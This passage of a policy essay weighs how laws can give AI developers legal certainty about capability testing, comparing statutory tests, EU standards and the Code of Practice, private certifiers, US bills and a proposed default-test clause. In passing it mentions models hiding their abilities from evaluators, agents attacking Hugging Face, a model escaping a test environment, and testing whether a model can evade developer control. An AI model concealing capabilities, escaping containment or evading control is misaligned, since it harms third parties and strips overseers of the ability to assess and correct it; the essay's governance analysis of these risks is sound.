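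This reply shows that an open-ended duty doesn't give better evidence by default, but flawed tests are still easier to fix under such a duty. A developer that finds a flaw in its own test can change it the same week, while a developer with a flawed statutory test has to keep running it and might not run any others. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) argues that measures get worse under pressure from the companies they measure, and that replacing each degraded test with a new one treats a general problem as a series of isolated ones. Whether a law can keep up depends on who may update the test and how quickly.

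Defenders also say that even a crude common test allows comparison. A thermometer that reads two degrees too high still shows which of two rooms is warmer, as long as the error is the same in both. Comparison works fairly well for one developer's successive models, or when a single body tests everybody's models with equal effort. But if each developer does its own elicitation, the company that tries least gets the lowest hacking score and looks safest. A common measure can even rank models in the wrong order, as GPT-4.5 and o3 show. The defenders' argument therefore holds only for laws that also specify who runs the test and how much effort they must make.

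A named test can serve as a minimum requirement without certifying that a model is safe. In an invented example, 100 of every 1,000 new models have a dangerous hacking ability, and a test flags 70 of those but also 45 of the 900 harmless ones. Of the 115 flagged models, 61% are dangerous, compared with 3.4% of the 885 that pass. Since 10% of all the models are dangerous, a pass is useful evidence of safety but doesn't guarantee it.

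Suppose developers learn to beat the test, and it flags only 30 of the 100 dangerous models. Among the models that pass, 7.6% are dangerous, compared with 10% of all models, so a pass is now weak evidence of safety. Among those that fail, 40% are still dangerous, four times the original rate. The test would therefore still be useful in a law that uses a failure to trigger closer examination, but a law that treats a pass as permission to release would let through 70 of the 100 dangerous models.

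## Can developers get legal certainty without a test fixed in statute?

Lawmakers can leave the test out of the statute and still let developers know in advance what testing will be enough. They usually have another body write the test, such as a standards body, a licensed private firm or a regulator, and they give developers a legal benefit for following it. The test is then easier to replace when it goes out of date. But developers get no certainty until the test exists, and in Europe most of the documents meant to provide that certainty are more than a year late.

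### Technical standards in the EU

EU product law has worked this way since the 1980s. Legislators set general requirements, and the European Commission asks European standards bodies to write technical standards for meeting them. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", which means officials must treat its product as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Companies don't have to follow the standard. A toy maker can use the European standard on flammability or prove in some other way that its toys are safe.

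The AI Act applies the same approach to general-purpose models and to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A technical standard for hacking tests would give a developer nearly everything supporters of named tests want. It could specify the tasks, tools and number of attempts, and standards bodies could revise it without new legislation. A developer with a better test could still use that instead.

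No such technical standard exists. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that in May 2023 the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for documents on high-risk systems. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline in August 2025. The first document, on quality management, came out in October 2026, almost three and a half years after the request. The Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models by then.

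If standards bodies fail to deliver a technical standard, the act lets the Commission write "common specifications" with the same legal effect. But the Commission has to ask for the standard first, so it can't yet do this for general-purpose models.

The delay also helped to postpone part of the law. In July 2026 the EU adopted an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. Its second recital says that late technical standards and late arrangements for national enforcement had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". The amendment moved the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

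It also simplifies documentation for small and medium-sized companies and for "small mid-caps", which have just outgrown that category and have up to about 750 employees, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. This is sensible if Europe resembles the United States, where Trebbi and colleagues found that the burden of regulation is heaviest for firms with around 500 employees.

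The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU mainly gave itself more time. This seems right about legal certainty. The extra sixteen months spare companies from interpreting the high-risk requirements alone for now, but they will have to do so in December 2027 if the documents are late again.

The omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, so frontier developers have had to evaluate their models without a technical standard since August 2025. Even a finished standard might soon be out of date, because standards bodies work by consensus and can take years to agree, while a hacking test may need replacing every few months. Small companies also struggle to spare staff for standards meetings, so large companies tend to have more influence over the text.

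### The Code of Practice

The Commission refers developers of general-purpose models to a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in less than a year and the Commission published in July 2025. The Code's chapter on safety and security, for models with systemic risk, covers four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation.

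The code names no test. Signatories promise to run "state-of-the-art" evaluations and can choose among methods such as question sets, practical tasks, adversarial testing and human trials. The code is more specific about how to run them:

- Elicitation should match what a realistic attacker could do, and evaluators should try to prevent the model from hiding its abilities.
- Evaluators need enough time, computing power and access to the model.
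- Results should be reproducible and should hold outside the test environment.
- Qualified outsiders should also evaluate the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searched and found nobody suitable.

These conditions address several ways a test score can mislead and leave developers free to change the tasks. But a developer still has to judge how much time is enough and how hard a realistic attacker would try.

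Smaller firms can comply in simpler ways and may be exempt from some reporting. They can also ask the AI Office for support, including with outside evaluation, but this support doesn't exempt them from the evaluations. A small firm also can't tell from the code how much simpler its testing may be.

Signing the code gives a developer less protection than following a technical standard would. The European Parliament notes that the Commission presents the code as comparable to a standard, although the code brings no presumption of conformity. Under the AI Act, signatories may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a technical standard exists, and the Commission takes their commitments into account when it sets fines. A developer that doesn't sign has to show that its own approach is adequate.

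The AI Office can organise a revision of the code without new legislation, so the code is quicker to change than the act and probably quicker than a technical standard. The code's main weakness is that it leaves so much open. When Meta refused to sign in July 2025, it complained, among other things, that the code introduced legal uncertainties.

### Safe harbours and private certifiers

An American proposal would give developers a larger reward by protecting them from lawsuits. Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for private verification of AI, wants experts to keep the expected level of care up to date, so that courts don't have to work it out after an accident.

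Dean Ball, then a Fathom fellow, worked out a detailed version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government commission would license several private certifiers, each of which would publish its own technical requirements and evaluations. A developer could opt in by choosing a certifier, which would audit it once a year. A certified developer could not be sued in tort over what other people did with its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

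Ball's plan protects a developer far more than a named test does. In the earlier case of the criminal who impersonated hospital staff, passing Protocol C-1 hardly helped the developer. Under Ball's plan, the hospital would probably lose its $80 million suit even if the certifier had never tested for impersonation. The developer would gain certainty largely at the hospital's expense, since the criminal is unlikely to have $80 million.

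Ball also suggests milder versions. The protection could end above a limit, such as $500 million of property damage, or certification could create only a presumption that the developer took reasonable care. With only a presumption, the hospital could try to prove that a careful developer would have done more.

Even the full version would not have helped OpenAI much after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Ball would keep developers liable for harm from their own use of a model, including when the model escapes from a test environment. The protection also wouldn't cover claims under statutes such as consumer protection laws, and California is suing OpenAI partly under its Unfair Competition Law.

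Certifiers could change their tests faster than a legislature or most agencies, because they would need nobody's permission. Ball hopes certifiers will use AI to write new evaluations automatically. Developers might therefore have to keep up with frequent changes, but they would learn about them from their certifier rather than from a court years later.

California considered a similar plan in SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. The bill would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have helped a developer defend itself against lawsuits over injury or property damage. The bill did not pass that year.

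Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has drafted a bill that would instead make it easier for injured people to sue AI developers.

### Would certifiers compete to be lenient?

If developers choose and pay their certifiers, a strict certifier could lose customers to a lenient one. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, suggests that this is a serious problem. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the auditors reported only 7% of factories as exceeding the limit for particles in the air, when 59% did.

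For some of the factories, the researchers then assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and these factories reduced their pollution.

Ball expects this problem and would make developers share the risk of choosing a lenient certifier. If the commission found that a certifier had been negligent, it could revoke the certifier's licence, and every developer the certifier had approved would lose its protection. This would give developers a reason to avoid certifiers with careless customers. Ball also suggests making certifiers' staff sell their shares in AI companies, limiting how many staff come from the industry, and keeping people who recently worked in the industry off certifiers' boards.

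But officials might hesitate to revoke a certifier's licence. With six frontier developers and two certifiers, revoking one licence could expose three companies to lawsuits, including two that had done nothing wrong. Ball calls the penalty a blunt instrument and would reserve it for serious misconduct. A certifier might also be lenient for years before an accident revealed it.

The Gujarat safeguards would act sooner. The commission could assign certifiers at random, pay them from a fund that all developers contribute to, and repeat some of their tests. That would remove much of the competition between certifiers, which Ball values because he thinks it would keep costs down and encourage better methods. Lawmakers could preserve some competition by letting developers choose from a short list, with certifiers still paid from the fund. They could also require certifiers to post a bond that they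 would forfeit for negligent work, so that a lenient certifier would risk more than its future fees.

### Tests written by a regulator

A legislature can also tell an agency to write the tests. American agencies can do this through binding rules or guidance. To issue a binding rule, an agency usually has to give public notice, allow time for comments and answer the main objections, which often takes more than a year. Guidance is much quicker, but it doesn't bind companies or courts. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* (2024), judges have been freer to reject an agency's reading of an unclear law, so guidance on the meaning of "adequate testing" is now a little less secure.

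Guidance can still be very useful to a company that has to satisfy the agency that wrote it, as Stern found with the FDA's guidance on medical devices.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the obvious agency to write AI tests. Daniel King, of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, notes that CAISI already develops evaluation methods but has no legal authority to regulate. A developer that follows CAISI's methods today may have better evidence to show a court, but it gets no presumption of conformity.

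*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by December 4, 2026.

| Proposal | Who evaluates the models | Main requirement | Sponsors and form |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Private verifiers | No binding federal safety standards | Lori Trahan (Democrat); revised bill |
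| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | Government approval before release | Adam Schiff (Democrat); bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards set by the government | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican); discussion draft |

Bills that Congress hasn't passed lapse when its current term ends on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again.

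The original FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, shows how verifiers could replace a named test. King explains that it applied its strictest duties to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over three years. These developers would each choose and hire a licensed verifier to examine their records and judge every six months whether their safety practices were adequate. A lower tier covered developers that earned over $50 million and had spent $1 billion or more on development. They would only need an auditor to confirm that they followed their own published frameworks.

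Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored that version, promised "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill was fairly clear about whom a developer must hire and when, but what counted as adequate would depend on the verifier. A developer could learn within six months whether that one expert body was satisfied, much sooner than it could get a court judgment, though a court wouldn't have to agree with the verifier. The objection about leniency applies here too, because the developer chooses its verifier.

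King praises the bill for leaving technical requirements out of the statute, where they would soon go out of date. But he also wants a model to count as a frontier model if it scores high enough on any of several benchmarks that the Commerce Department would choose and update. These positions are compatible because errors matter less in a benchmark that decides which models need examination than in one that decides which models are safe. The benchmarks would also cover capable models trained with less than 10^26 operations, which the current threshold misses.

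The MONITOR Act would give developers the most certainty about whether they could release a particular model, because they would need approval and would know when they had it. But they wouldn't know in advance what they had to show to get it. The SAFE AI Act could tell them through government-set safety standards, and evaluators working inside a company could warn it early about a weak test. But Hashim and colleagues note that most of the act's measures wouldn't apply until 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028.

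The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A developer could therefore meet every government safety standard and still have to pay for a model's mistakes.

### The January 2027 deadlines

The White House has obtained faster commitments by making them voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an AI safety accord in September 2026 that set no dates, but dates followed in December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company has agreed to form a safety team, hire an outside auditor and publish a roadmap for technical safety controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and each will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

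These will be the companies' own standards, so six companies could write six different ones. The accord sets no date for the auditors to finish their work. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "police yourselves". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter requirements for auditors, but the Gujarat experiment suggests the question is a good one.

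The companies can change their standards as quickly as they like, but the accord gives them little legal certainty because regulators and courts don't have to accept those standards. Publishing a standard could even increase a company's legal risk, because a plaintiff could cite any failure to follow it as evidence of carelessness or deception. Small developers aren't part of the accord, but courts and customers might start to expect the same controls from them.

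Many advocacy groups want the government to take over writing AI safety standards. In a September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports and other organisations asked Senate leaders to make such standards binding and to require independent audits.

### Fixing the process instead of the test

A statute can also specify how developers choose and report their tests. The simplest way is to list the dangers they must test for, as California does indirectly through its definition of catastrophic risk. Developers then know what to look for, and the list can stay in the statute because dangers such as biological weapons change more slowly than the tests for them. But a developer can cover every item on the list with poor tests, and may ignore dangers that the legislature left out.

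A required reporting format makes poor tests easier to spot. If every developer must state the model version, the tools, the number of attempts and any further training, readers can tell when one company gave its model ten attempts at each task and another gave only one. An agency could update the format once a year at little cost. According to the AEI report, the three state laws are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, so a common format would fit them easily. Developers would be certain about what they had to report, but not about whether their tests were good enough.

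Lawmakers could also make developers publish their reasons for choosing a test before they run it. A developer that writes its reasons after seeing the results can choose whichever test looks best, and a regulator would have to guess whether it had done so. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, an opinion article on the FRONTIER Act, Germer (2026) argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification.

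None of these steps tells a developer that it has done enough. A default test can. An agency publishes a test for each danger, and a developer that runs it has met its duty to test for that danger. A developer that thinks it has something better may use that instead if it explains why. A short clause could combine all of these ideas:

1. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer shall test whether the model can (a) help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, (b) carry out a cyberattack without human supervision, or (c) evade its developer's control.
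2. For each danger, the developer shall use the default test published by the Office, or another test that it reasonably believes is at least as likely to reveal the danger.
3. A developer that uses another test shall file its reasons with the Office before running the test, and publish them with the results.
4. A developer that runs a default test properly has met its duty to test for that danger, unless it knows of evidence that the test would miss the danger in its model. A good result does not establish that the model is safe.
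5. The developer shall report every run in the format that the Office sets.
6. A default test expires after twelve months unless the Office renews it.
7. The Office shall run the default tests free of charge for any developer with annual revenue below $50 million that asks.

If the Office falls behind, the default test expires and developers have to choose their own tests until a new one is ready. They lose some certainty, but the duty to test continues, and nobody has to keep running an obsolete test.

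### A large and a small developer under the clause

Suppose the default test for cyberattacks is Protocol C-1, version 3, and a developer with $10 billion in revenue thinks it is too narrow. Its researchers have built a new test, a simulated hospital network in which a model can exploit software flaws or trick the staff. They try both tests on ten older models that professional hackers have found to be dangerous. Protocol C-1 flags seven, and the new test flags nine. The developer files these results as its reasons for using the new test, then runs it on its latest model.

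With only ten models, a difference of two could easily be due to chance. If the clause required proof that a replacement was better, hardly any replacements would qualify, so the clause requires only a reasonable belief. That wording brings back some of the uncertainty of an open-ended duty, but only for developers that choose to replace the default.

This developer can't simply return to Protocol C-1, though. Its own research shows that the protocol misses some attacks, so paragraph 4 may no longer protect the developer. That is fair to the public, but it gives companies a reason not to look for flaws in the default test. The Office could reduce this problem by letting developers that report a flaw keep relying on the default for a few months.

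The current state laws exempt a developer with $10 million in revenue, but legislators could extend the duty to small companies. If they did, and the default tests were automated, running them would save the developer $1.8 million a year compared with an open-ended duty, as in the earlier cost example. Under paragraph 7, it could instead give the model to the Office and pay for little more than its own staff's time. If the Office later replaced the biology test with a $1.9 million human trial, taxpayers would pay for the trial, but the developer might still have to wait eight weeks or more for the result.

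If a criminal then used the small developer's model to impersonate hospital staff, the Office couldn't penalise the developer for inadequate testing, because the developer ran Protocol C-1 properly and knew of no evidence that the protocol would miss the danger. The hospital could still sue for negligence, because the clause covers only the duty to test. Lawmakers who wanted to protect the developer further could add Ball's presumption of reasonable care and limit it to the dangers that the default test measures. The presumption then wouldn't apply to impersonation, which the test doesn't measure.

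The clause also depends on somebody reading the reasons developers file. British companies listed on the London Stock Exchange have worked under a similar system for decades: they must follow a corporate governance code or explain why they haven't. In *Corporate governance in the UK*, Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010) studied 245 companies between 1998 and 2004. More of them followed the code over time, but those that departed from it often gave standard explanations from which investors could learn very little.

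AI developers might do the same, or they might run the default test and stop looking for other dangers. The Office would therefore need the power to reject empty explanations and staff who could recognise them. It could also publish its decisions so that later developers would know which replacements it had accepted. The best of those could become the next default tests.
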